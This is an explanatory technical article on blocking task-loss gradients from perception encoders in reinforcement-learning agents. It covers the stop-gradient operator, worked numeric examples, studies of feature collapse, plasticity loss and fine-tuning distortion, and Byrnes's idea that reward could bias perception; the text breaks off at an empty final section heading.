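# Blocking task-loss gradients from a perception encoder: methods, protections and costs

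## What does it mean to block a gradient from reaching an encoder?

Agents that learn from images, such as game-playing programs and robots, usually have two main parts. The encoder is a neural network that turns a raw observation, such as a camera frame, into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent, the representation or the features. The policy chooses an action using only the latent. Many agents also have a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. A policy that trains alongside a critic is also called an actor.

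In *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an encoder compresses each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers. The policy cannot use anything the encoder leaves out, so it matters what the encoder is trained on. One option is to train the whole agent, including the encoder, on reward. The other is to train the encoder only on observations and train the policy on reward, using the encoder's output. The second option blocks the gradient, which means cutting the path by which the policy's errors would otherwise change the encoder.

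In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) trained agents on Atari video games, wiped the output layers that produced the policy and the value estimates, kept everything below, and trained again. The agents relearned the policy far faster than they had first learned it, which suggests that most of the original training time had gone into learning the encoder's representation.

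### Losses, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

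Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards, one layer at a time. Where a policy sits on top of an encoder, the calculation first finds how the loss $L$ depends on the latent $z$, and only then how the latent depends on an encoder weight $w$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

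A loss on the policy can directly affect the encoder's weights only through the gradient $\partial L/\partial z$. Setting this gradient to zero stops the loss from changing the encoder, while the policy keeps learning.

### Task losses and label-free objectives

A task loss is any training loss that depends on the task the agent has to perform. There are four common kinds.

- Reward prediction: the network predicts the reward of the present moment. Shelhamer and colleagues reduced this to sorting moments of an Atari game into negative, zero and positive reward.
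- Value estimation: the network predicts all the reward still to come. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, minimised the square of $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward that arrives, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The loss is small when each estimate agrees with the reward just received plus the best estimate one step later.
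- Reward maximisation: there is no target to match. The policy-gradient rule, in the form that Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, give it, changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to $\sum_t R_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|h_t)$. In words, it raises the probability of each action $a_t$, given the agent's memory $h_t$, according to the total reward $R_t$ that followed.
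- Imitation: the target is what a demonstrator did. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, recorded human operators steering a two-armed robot through 40,543 episodes, and trained an action module to recover the operators' next 50 steps of movement from a noisy copy.

A label-free objective needs only observations, sometimes together with the actions. The simplest example is an autoencoder: a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the latent, and the loss is the difference between the copy and the original. Shelhamer and colleagues put the contrast in symbols. Supervised learning minimises $L(f(x), y)$, where a person has supplied the label $y$; reconstruction minimises $L(f(x), x)$; self-supervised learning minimises $L(f(x), s(x))$, where $s$ is some rule that manufactures a label from the data. One of their rules swapped a frame in a short sequence for a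 frame from a nearby time, and the network had to find the impostor. Another asked which actions had come between a series of frames. (Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to match related observations with each other, belongs to the same family.)

They point out that reward is sparse and late in many tasks, whereas losses of this sort give a training signal at every step. They also count reward prediction as self-supervision, because the environment supplies the reward without human labelling. That grouping is misleading when the question is what shapes an encoder. If the reward function changes but the recorded frames and actions stay the same, the gradient of a reward-prediction loss changes and that of an autoencoder loss does not. The distinction is less clear for imitation. Predicting an action from the frames before *and* after it means working out how the world moves, whereas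 predicting it from only the frame before means working out what the demonstrator chose to do.

### The stop-gradient operator

The software that carries out backpropagation has a built-in way of setting $\partial L/\partial z$ to zero. TensorFlow calls it stop_gradient and PyTorch calls it detach, as *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) notes. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, write the rule in two parts:

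$$\mathrm{sg}(f_\theta) = f_\theta, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{sg}(f_\theta) = 0$$

The operator does nothing in the forward pass, when the network computes its output, and returns zero in the backward pass, when the software computes derivatives. The documentation of JAX, another such library, gives the example of squaring 3, where the result is 9 and the derivative is 6. Wrapping the input in a stop-gradient before squaring leaves the result at 9 but makes the derivative 0.

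No ordinary function behaves like this, since a function that returns its input unchanged has derivative 1. The operator is really an instruction to the software about which dependencies to ignore. To detach an encoder one passes $\mathrm{sg}(z)$ to the policy in place of $z$, so that the whole training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{label-free}}(z) + L_{\text{task}}(\mathrm{sg}(z))$$

It is often a change of one line of code. The policy receives exactly the same numbers as before.

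Shen and colleagues warn that a stop-gradient turns the update into a "semi-gradient", which may not be the gradient of any objective, so training could in principle cycle without converging. This risk looks mild for a detached encoder, because the encoder follows the gradient of its own loss, which does not include the policy's weights, though the policy's actions do affect which images arrive. In practice, the policy still has to learn from a latent whose meaning keeps shifting. To deal with this, *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) keeps fixed copies of the encoders alongside the ones in training, and *Beyond Isolation* (2026) updates its encoder only periodically.

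### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two weights. The encoder multiplies the observation $x = 1$ by $w = 0.5$ to produce the latent $z = wx = 0.5$. A head, standing in for the policy or the critic, multiplies the latent by $v = 2$ and outputs $y = vz = 1$. The target is 3. The task loss is the squared error, halved to simplify the derivatives, so it equals $\tfrac12(1-3)^2 = 2$.

Backpropagation starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is $y - 3 = -2$. Multiplying this by the latent gives the gradient for the head's weight, $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$. Multiplying it instead by the head's weight, $v$, gives the gradient for the latent, $-2 \times 2 = -4$. Multiplying the latent's gradient by the observation, which is 1, gives the gradient for the encoder's weight, also $-4$. The encoder's gradient is four times the head's and contains $v$ as a factor. In a real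 agent, the head's weights start out random, so early in training the task loss moves the encoder in directions that have little to do with the images.

We next add a label-free loss. A decoder with its weight fixed at 1 reconstructs $x$ from $z$. It outputs 0.5 but the target is 1, so the reconstruction loss is $\tfrac12(0.5-1)^2 = 0.125$ and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $-0.5$.

In coupled training, the task loss also updates the encoder, so the two gradients on $w$ add to $-4.5$. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ moves from 0.5 to 0.95. A stop-gradient between the latent and the head blocks the task gradient, leaving only $-0.5$, so $w$ moves to 0.55. The head's weight goes from 2 to 2.1 in both cases because the head receives the same latent in the forward pass.

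On the next forward pass, the coupled agent outputs 1.995 and the detached one 1.155. The task loss falls from 2 to about 0.51 for the coupled agent but only to about 1.70 for the detached one, so blocking the gradient slows task learning here. If the task loss alone trained the encoder, without reconstruction, and the steps were very small, $w$ would settle near 1.29 and $v$ near 2.33. Their product is 3, so the task loss would be zero and nothing would correct the decoder's output of 1.29 for an observation of 1. The detached agent ends at $w = 1$ and $v = 3$, which solves the task and keeps the latent faithful to the observation.

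The coupled agent with both losses can end there too, so the toy model shows no conflict between the losses. It can't show one, because it has only one number to encode and nothing else needs space in the latent. The losses can conflict only if the latent is too small to hold everything in the image.

### The range of designs

Real agents differ in how much of the task gradient they block, from none to all of it. The table shows which losses update the encoder's weights. The task losses train the policy and the critic in every row.

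| Design | Label-free loss updates the encoder? | Critic's loss updates the encoder? | Policy's loss updates the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | None in use | Yes | Yes |
| Coupled, with an added label-free loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partly blocked (critic only) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detached | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen | Only beforehand | No | No |

The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues has no separate policy and takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. It is still coupled, because the value loss trains every layer. Shelhamer and colleagues also let task-loss gradients reach the encoder, but trained it on label-free losses too.

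Partial blocking is common, and many agents known for end-to-end training already stop one gradient from reaching the encoder. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) combined an actor-critic algorithm with an autoencoder and stopped the actor's gradient before the convolutional layers, so that only the critic and the autoencoder trained them. This slowed the training signal to the encoder. To compensate, the paper changed how it updated the critic's target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic, so that the encoder in that copy updated faster than the rest. According to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), most later papers also blocked the actor's gradient and let the critic's through.

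A design described as detached can still let some of the task gradient through. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes MERLIN, Wayne and colleagues' memory agent, as detached from the reinforcement learner. Wayne and colleagues did stop the policy's gradient, but they also trained a decoder to predict future reward from the latent and let that gradient through so that the latent would favour things that matter for reward. In the table's terms, MERLIN is therefore partly blocked. Wayne and colleagues also report that the agent did not need the block on the policy's gradient, and that they included it to show that the two modules were independent. MERLIN's success is therefore weak evidence that blocking itself helps.

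The robot model of Choghari and colleagues also blocks one loss from its pretrained vision-language model but not another. Its action module reads stop-gradient copies of the vision-language model's internal vectors, so the loss on continuous movements has zero gradient on that model. Robot researchers call this arrangement knowledge insulation. But the vision-language model also learns to predict the same movements as a string of discrete symbols, and the gradient of this imitation loss does reach its weights.

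Stooke and colleagues use a detached encoder, which keeps learning from a contrastive loss while the agent plays but receives no reinforcement-learning gradient. A frozen encoder has stopped learning altogether. Ha and Schmidhuber trained theirs on 10,000 runs of a car driving at random, then froze it. The encoder and decoder together had about 4.3 million weights, the memory network had about 420,000, and the controller that chose the actions had 867. In the racing task, only the controller's weights depended on reward. Ha and Schmidhuber tuned them with an evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, so there was no task gradient to block.

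### Stop-gradients with other purposes

A stop-gradient in an agent's code most often fixes a learning target, so its presence does not show that the encoder is detached. In the value loss of Mnih and colleagues, the network's own estimate appears both as the prediction and inside the target. They hold the target's weights fixed while the prediction moves towards it. The prediction's gradient still reaches every layer of the encoder, so the value loss trains all of it.

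*Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* blocks gradients in both ways in one agent. Its encoders learn to predict the code of the next state, with a stop-gradient on the target code. Many methods do this to help avoid collapse, in which an encoder gives nearly the same code for every input. The agent also blocks the gradients of the value function and the policy from reaching the encoders, and only this second block makes the encoders detached.

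Some uses involve no reward. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built an autoencoder that replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry $e$ in a learned codebook. Two of the three terms in its loss are $\|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e\|^2$ and $\beta\|z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e]\|^2$, where $z_e(x)$ is the encoder's output and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. Both terms have the same value apart from the weight $\beta$, but the first moves the codebook towards the encoder's output and the second moves the encoder's output towards the codebook. The stop-gradients let the designer set the two speeds separately.

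### Where the two approaches come from

Separately trained encoders came before the end-to-end agents that displaced them. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues wrote that the earlier work closest to their Atari agent was a method that trained autoencoders on camera images and then learned values from the resulting codes. They argued that an agent trained end-to-end might instead find features directly relevant to telling good actions from bad. Their agent beat all previous methods on six of seven games. A larger version in 2015 reached roughly the level of a professional games tester across 49 games, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented it as the first general-purpose agent to learn a wide range of hard tasks end-to-end from raw pixels. Stooke and colleagues trace the standard practice of learning features and policy jointly to that agent.

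"End-to-end" has two meanings. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) uses it for learning actions from pixels without hand-crafted features, which is possible with a detached encoder. Stooke and colleagues use it for joint training, which requires the encoder to stay attached.

Researchers continued to train encoders separately through those years, mostly where joint training was impractical or failed. Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, wanted a real robot to push blocks and lift a bag of rice with a spatula. Learning directly from images would have required an impractical amount of data or a specially instrumented laboratory, so they used three stages: a controller that did not use vision collected images, an autoencoder learned from those images to report the positions of things in the scene, and a second controller learned to act on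 those positions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts separately because reinforcement learning struggles to train millions of weights from reward. Wayne and colleagues found that end-to-end agents struggled with memory and could not learn the children's card game of finding matching pairs. MERLIN, whose memory stored latents shaped mainly by prediction, found an optimal strategy.

Even so, joint training remained the default. A few researchers had tried detaching the encoder in model-free agents, which learn without a predictive model of the environment, but only as a side experiment, and their agents had scored worse than those trained end to end. Stooke and colleagues described their 2021 result as the first in which a detached encoder did as well or better. Even their encoder fell behind on some Atari games, particularly Breakout and Space Invaders.

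## What goes wrong when reward trains the encoder?

The detached encoder of Stooke and colleagues performed worse on a few Atari games, so blocking the task gradient only makes sense if that gradient does some damage. It can do so in several ways, but researchers have tested blocking as a fix for only some of them. In a few of those tests, a milder fix worked as well or better.

### Too little reward to learn from

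The policy-gradient rule scales the update for each action by the total reward that followed it. If an agent has never scored, every update is zero, and the encoder gets no gradient however many frames it processes. A value loss still produces a gradient because the network's random initial estimates are inconsistent, but that gradient carries no information about the task. The estimates can become consistent by all going to zero, which can happen even if the encoder gives every frame the same latent.

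Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of collapse in Atari agents. They measured the feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features differ from one game state to another, on samples of 5,000 states. It was higher in Pong, where points come often, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of moves before scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, some agents' features collapsed. Giving one agent an extra set of arbitrary quantities to predict raised its feature rank and its score there, so even a meaningless target was better for the features than almost no reward. The same extra targets could hurt in complex games with frequent rewards. The remedy Lyle and colleagues propose, a penalty that holds some extra outputs near their initial values, leaves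 the task gradient connected.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, came closer to testing a block. They compared two versions of PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. In one, the actor and critic had separate networks, so the critic's gradient could not affect the features the policy used. In the other, the two shared every layer except the last. Sharing helped in the Atari game Phoenix, where rewards are frequent, but hurt when the researchers hid each reward with 90% probability. In Gravitar, where rewards are sparse, the shared features collapsed completely, and the agent's performance collapsed as a result. Because only the amount of reward changed, the Phoenix comparison supports blocking the critic's gradient when rewards are rare and allowing it when they are common. It provides little evidence about a full block, since the policy's own gradient trained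 the features in both versions.

Evidence for a full block comes from a laser-tag game in which Stooke and colleagues' reward-only agent never scored above zero, while an agent with a detached encoder, trained on a label-free loss, learned to play. But a third agent, which had the same label-free loss and kept the reward gradient connected, did at least as well, so the improvement came from the added loss. Scarce reward is therefore a reason to give the encoder another objective, but not by itself a reason to block the reward gradient.

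### Features that suit only one reward

A task loss does not reward an encoder for keeping information that the task doesn't need. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an optimal representation in a way that favors discarding such information. An encoder $\phi^*$ is optimal if a head on top of it can reach the lowest loss possible for any combination of encoder and head, and if no other encoder that allows this loss has fewer distinct latents.

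If a robot is in a corridor with a charger at the right-hand end, its best action is always "go right", so the smallest code for the actor is a single latent. The critic has to distinguish between positions because their distances from the charger differ. Neither needs the colour of the walls, so a later task that depended on colour would require learning it from scratch. The paper argues that an encoder shared by the actor and the critic generally can't be optimal for both, because they need different information.

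Real networks rarely compress this far. A gradient that ignores wall colour doesn't erase it, and even untrained convolutional layers preserve much of the information in their input. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) reports five Pong agents whose encoders kept their random starting weights. They finished with scores between +16 and +20, out of a maximum of +21, but took at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent that trained its encoder.

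The best evidence on narrowing comes from encoders trained without reward. Stooke and colleagues trained one on expert demonstrations from four simulated control environments, for only 20,000 updates, then froze it and trained policies on top of it in four others. The policies did as well as or better than agents trained end to end in those environments. A similar attempt across eight Atari games gave mixed results. The end-to-end agents learned their features from the new task's reward, so the comparison shows that features learned without reward transfer well. It did not include features learned from an earlier task's reward, so the claim that those transfer badly remains an inference.

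Some evidence suggests that not every reward narrows what an encoder represents. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that, in language models that take images as input, reinforcement learning after pretraining gave the vision encoder stronger representations than supervised fine-tuning did. An encoder trained with the paper's method outperformed a substantially larger one when each was used in such a model. Questions about images can be about nearly anything in them, so a reward for answering correctly probably leads the encoder to keep far more information than a reward for reaching a charger does.

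### Targets that move

Bootstrapping means training a value estimate towards a target that is partly built from the network's own estimates. In the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, only $r$ comes from the environment. Suppose a new network happens to output 0.3 for one frame and $-0.2$ for the next, with no reward in between and $\gamma = 0.99$. The loss pulls the first estimate down towards about $-0.2$, although nothing in the game justifies either number. If the gradient reaches the encoder, the encoder changes to fit this target. The second estimate then changes too, so the encoder has to fit a different target.

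In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect with a fixed set of 15,000 steps that a random policy collected in Cheetah Run, a simulated running task. They trained a critic on this data until it converged, then trained an actor to choose the actions the critic rated highest. The agents below differed only in how they treated the encoder. The best run in the data scored 10.8.

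| Encoder | Average return |
|---|---|
| Value loss trains it on plain images | 9.2 |
| Frozen at random weights | 43.6 |
| Frozen, with weights taken from the agent in the last row | 77.6 |
| Value loss trains it on randomly shifted images | 86.5 |

The agent with the worst return had the lowest value loss, a tenth of the best agent's, because it had fitted the noise in its own targets. Its value estimates matched those targets almost perfectly from the start but matched the rewards that followed much less well. Its features were also 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the image. Cetin and colleagues call this catastrophic self-overfitting.

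In this direct test of blocking, random weights beat trained ones by more than 30 points, although the spread between runs was around 20 points for the frozen encoders. But the top agent in the table is coupled. Shifting each image by a few pixels smooths the gradient enough for the value loss to train a good encoder, and the better of the two frozen encoders was trained the same way. Scaling up the rewards also raised the return on plain images to 38.6. Cetin and colleagues settled on A-LIX, which smooths the encoder's gradient rather than blocking it.

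Bigger encoders seem to have more trouble. Zhai, Peng and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Visual Reinforcement Learning via Asymmetric Interactive Cooperation*, measured oscillation as

$$\frac{\sum_t \|g_t\|}{\left\|\sum_t g_t\right\|}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient on the encoder's last convolutional layer at step $t$. This is the distance travelled divided by the distance gained. It equals 1 if every step goes the same way, and 3 for the steps $+1, -1, +1$. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the 18-layer network ResNet-18 oscillated far more than a four-layer encoder and drove worse. The same ResNet-18 didn't oscillate when it learned to classify photographs from labels.

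Zhai and colleagues then kept the value gradient away from the ResNet. They trained it to convergence on prediction losses, froze it while the policy learned, and repeated the cycle. The resulting agent drove much better than one that combined the same prediction losses with the value gradient, so this comparison again tested the blocking itself. The block was only partial, because one of the prediction losses was for reward. An encoder that kept updating while the policy learned, with the value gradient still blocked, did worse than the alternating version. They attributed this to the latent changing while the policy was learning from it.

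Training the encoder with reward can be unstable even without bootstrapping. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several sampled answers against each other instead of using value estimates. One experiment on eight tasks compared updating only the vision encoder, only the language model, or both. Updating the encoder made the gradients explode and soon hurt object detection on COCO, a standard set of photographs. Detection was one of the eight rewarded tasks, so narrowing is a poor explanation for the decline. The final recipe freezes the encoder. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that freezing the encoder raised the average scores of two models with 38 billion weights each.

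These two results don't contradict *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, despite the apparent tension. That paper claims that reinforcement learning is better for the encoder than supervised fine-tuning, whereas these results come from comparing reinforcement learning with leaving the encoder unchanged.

### Lost rank and lost plasticity

Moving targets also do slower damage. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked it with the effective rank of the features. Put the features into a matrix with one row of $d$ numbers for each situation. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_d$ in decreasing order, give the strength of the features along each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

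$$\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k \ge 0.99\,(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d)$$

If the singular values are 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is 2, because the first two make up 99% of the total.

In agents learning from fixed sets of Atari games, the effective rank dropped steeply after the first stretch of learning. Networks with 512 features ended up using between 20 and 100 directions, and scores generally fell as the rank did. With more updates per new frame, the rank dropped sooner.

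To find the cause, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues restarted the network from fresh weights in every round of fitting, but the rank still collapsed. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total reward that had actually followed. In their mathematical analysis of simplified networks, each round of training fits a slightly simplified version of the last round's estimates, and the rank falls as these simplifications add up. As a remedy, they tested a penalty on the singular values.

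A network with few directions left has trouble learning anything new. Lyle and colleagues showed this without a game, by training networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to match the outputs of a randomly weighted network. They then swapped in a new random network 30 times, with the same training budget each time. Small networks got steadily worse at fitting each new set of targets, but networks with around a million weights did not. Atari agents showed the same decline in most games, but it was modest. Lyle and colleagues call a network's declining ability to learn from new data "capacity loss", though it is now more commonly called "plasticity loss".

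The policy's features can also lose rank. Moalla and colleagues saw this in PPO agents on five of six Atari games, and performance collapsed in three. In a collapsed agent, every unit in the last hidden layer had stopped activating, so the agent chose among its actions with the same near-uniform probabilities whatever was on the screen. PPO is meant to prevent sudden policy changes by dropping a state from the gradient once an update has shifted the probability of an action in that state by more than a set ratio. But this limit is applied to each state separately. When the features of different states become nearly parallel, an update for one state also shifts the policy in the others, and the limit no longer holds. The actor and critic had separate networks in these runs, and the critic's rank was still high, so the collapse did not come from the critic's gradient.

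None of these studies tested whether blocking the gradient would fix the problem, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. They measured the outputs of the last hidden layer, well above the convolutional layers, which were the only layers Stooke and colleagues detached. With that block in place, the value loss would still train the hidden layer and could still damage its features.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found the trouble in the critic. They compared the share of active units in agents trained with and without random image shifts. Without the shifts, the critic lost many of its active units, but the encoder's share followed much the same course either way. They then swapped in a frozen encoder pretrained on labelled photographs, which task gradients could not change. The shifts still improved learning by a wide margin,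 so this benefit did not come from repairing the encoder. Stooke and colleagues also needed image shifts with frozen encoders in simulated control tasks.

The dead units in Norton's Pong agents are another example of this. A dead unit outputs zero for every input, so it gets no gradient and stays dead. In the first trained layer above the frozen random encoder, only 3 to 6 of 64 units were alive at the end of training. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the latents form a tight cluster far from zero. A unit with random weights tends to be either on or off for the whole cluster, and the units that are off for all of it never recover. Subtracting the average screen from every frame left 59 to 63 units alive. Agents with this change reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none without it reached that score in 50 million.

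The encoder was frozen in both cases, so blocking gradients doesn't protect the layers above it and can even make things worse for them. Norton found that early in training, a trained encoder moved its latents closer to zero relative to their spread, a useful adjustment that a frozen encoder can't make.

The causes of plasticity loss are still unsettled, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a theory with two causal mechanisms and a remedy called sample weight decay. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the policy's randomness strongly affects how much plasticity PPO agents with continuous actions lose. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in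 which the critic's plasticity mattered most, and treats runaway value estimates as one cause of severe plasticity loss. If causes like these dominate, blocking task-loss gradients from the encoder will do little about them.

### An untrained head damages a trained encoder

The failures described so far affect encoders that learn from scratch. Training can also damage a pretrained encoder's features from the first update, because the new head on top of it starts with random weights.

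A two-layer linear model shows why. Let the encoder be a matrix $B$, so that the latent is $z = Bx$, and let the head be a list of weights $v$, so that the output is $v^\top Bx$. The residual is $e = y - v^\top Bx$, the gap between the right answer and the output, and the loss is $\tfrac12 e^2$. Raising the encoder weight $B_{ij}$ by a small amount changes the latent's entry $z_i$ by $x_j$ times that amount, and the output by $v_i x_j$ times that amount. By the chain rule,

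$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_{ij}} = -e\,v_i\,x_j, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad \nabla_B L = -e\,v\,x^\top$$

The encoder's gradient is the negative product of the residual, the head's weights and the input. The head's weights determine which way the latent moves for a given error. A new head's weights are random, so the error moves the pretrained features in an arbitrary direction. These updates tend to be largest at the start, when the head is least accurate.

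Training changes the features only along directions present in the training inputs. If a pattern $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, so that $x^\top u = 0$, the gradient does not change $Bu$, and the latent for that pattern stays where pretraining left it. A single head must then work with both the changed and unchanged features.

Suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has given the encoder the perfect weights $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The ideal head is $v = 1$, but the new head starts at 2. The training data contain only the input $(1, 0)$, whose answer is 1. If the encoder is frozen, the head falls to 1 and every answer is right. If the head and encoder both train in very small steps, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ always change by the same amount, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its initial value of 3. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, at $v \approx 1.82$ and $b_1 \approx 0.55$.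 The model now gets the training input right, but $b_2$ is still 1, so it outputs 1.82 for the input $(0, 1)$ instead of 1.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version for linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. If the pretrained features are good and the test data include directions missing from the training data, the error on those test data stays above a bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The bound grows with the head's initial error.

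They also tested real image classifiers under ten kinds of shift between training and test images. For example, they trained one classifier on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. They trained another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training method | Images like the training set | Shifted images |
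|---|---|---|
| Encoder and head together | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only, encoder frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then both together | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Freezing the encoder lowered accuracy by about two points on familiar images and raised it by about seven on shifted ones. In the test that began with sketches, the gain was 24 points. This is another direct test of blocking in which a milder method did better. Training the head first and then letting the gradient reach the encoder gave the best average on both familiar and shifted images. This method works perfectly in the toy example, because once $v$ has reached 1 the residual is zero and the encoder gets no gradient.

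The measured features fit the theory only loosely. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but in the linear model, features outside the training directions do not move at all. The results matched the prediction about the remedy more closely, since training the head first cut both movements to about a twentieth of those amounts.

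Freezing also did worse than full fine-tuning when the theory's conditions failed. With a weaker pretrained encoder, full fine-tuning reached 71% on shifted images and the frozen encoder reached 66%. When the test images closely resembled the training set, full fine-tuning reached 92.3% and the frozen encoder 82.7%. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a more recent case from imitation learning, in which freezing a pretrained encoder cut the success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 97.0% to 77.2%, because the frozen features held too little of the detail that the robot's movements depended on.

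All these experiments trained on fixed targets. Training the head first is harder for an agent that learns from reward, because its value targets keep changing as the policy improves, so the head never quite finishes training. A common compromise is to give the encoder a lower learning rate. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained encoders inside DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model, at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the network. On one dataset, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tried giving the head a higher learning rate, which worked less well than training the head first.

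### Cues that merely go along with reward

The same gradient formula explains how an encoder can pick up a shortcut, a cue that is correlated with the reward but doesn't cause it. Suppose the reward depends on a small object that contributes $c$ to the input, where $c$ is 1 or $-1$. Throughout training, the background's brightness happens to match the object and contributes $3c$. The encoder has one weight for each, both starting at zero, and the head's weight is fixed at 1. The gradient is proportional to the input, so the background weight grows three times as fast. Training stops at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, where the output is $0.1c + 0.9c = c$. The task loss is then zero, but nine tenths of the output comes from the background. If the background later reverses while $c = 1$, the output is $-0.8$ instead of 1.

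Experimental support for blocking as a cure for reward shortcuts is indirect, because it comes from fine-tuning on labelled data. In one test by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, a classifier learned the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. Across the test's 17 animal categories, full fine-tuning scored slightly higher than the frozen encoder on familiar kinds of animal (97.1% against 96.5%) but lower on new kinds (77.8% against 82.2%). Relying on fur colour would produce that pattern, but so would distorted features, and we can't tell from the accuracies which was responsible. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* considers both distortion and simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest features that fit the data. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization*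 (2024) describes the same trade-off between familiar and new kinds of data as a general risk of fine-tuning on small datasets.

Blocking the reward gradient would solve only part of the problem at best. In the example above, an autoencoder with a single number in its latent would still weight the object and the background in a ratio of 1 to 3, because the data has no frames in which the two disagree. With a larger latent and some frames in which they do disagree, a label-free encoder could keep both. But the policy still learns from reward, so if the background predicts reward well enough during training, the policy can rely on it and ignore the object, even though the latent describes both correctly.

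## Can an agent learn to see what it is rewarded for seeing?

An encoder that has learned a shortcut still responds to something in the scene, though it is the wrong part. A worse failure would be for its output to drift towards whatever brings reward, regardless of what the camera shows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, calls this wishful thinking in the blog post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* ("RL" means reinforcement learning). If Byrnes is right, a reward gradient could make perception less accurate even when it is plentiful and stable.

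### A reward that depends on perception

Byrnes's original example was a person who finds ocean scenes rewarding to look at. If reward trained this person's vision, they would eventually learn to see ocean scenes everywhere. Byrnes later withdrew the example after coming to think that fixed circuits in the brainstem judge landscapes by simple visual cues. Learning in the cortex can't alter those circuits, so mistaking a car park for an ocean would bring no extra reward.

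Byrnes now prefers the example of a report card. Seeing straight A's feels good, but the brainstem can't read. Only the learned model in the cortex can interpret the card, so the reward depends on that model's output. If a learning rule adjusted the same model in whatever direction raises reward, the model could learn to read every card as good news, even if the grades hadn't improved.

The argument requires that reward depend on the output of learned perception, and that training change that same perception so as to increase reward. Byrnes has revised other parts of the post, and in a note at the top he warns readers not to assume that he still endorses all of it. In two further notes, he narrows his claim about the brain from reward having no role in sensory processing to its having no *direct* role in *low-level* sensory processing. These revisions do not change either requirement.

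### The report card in numbers

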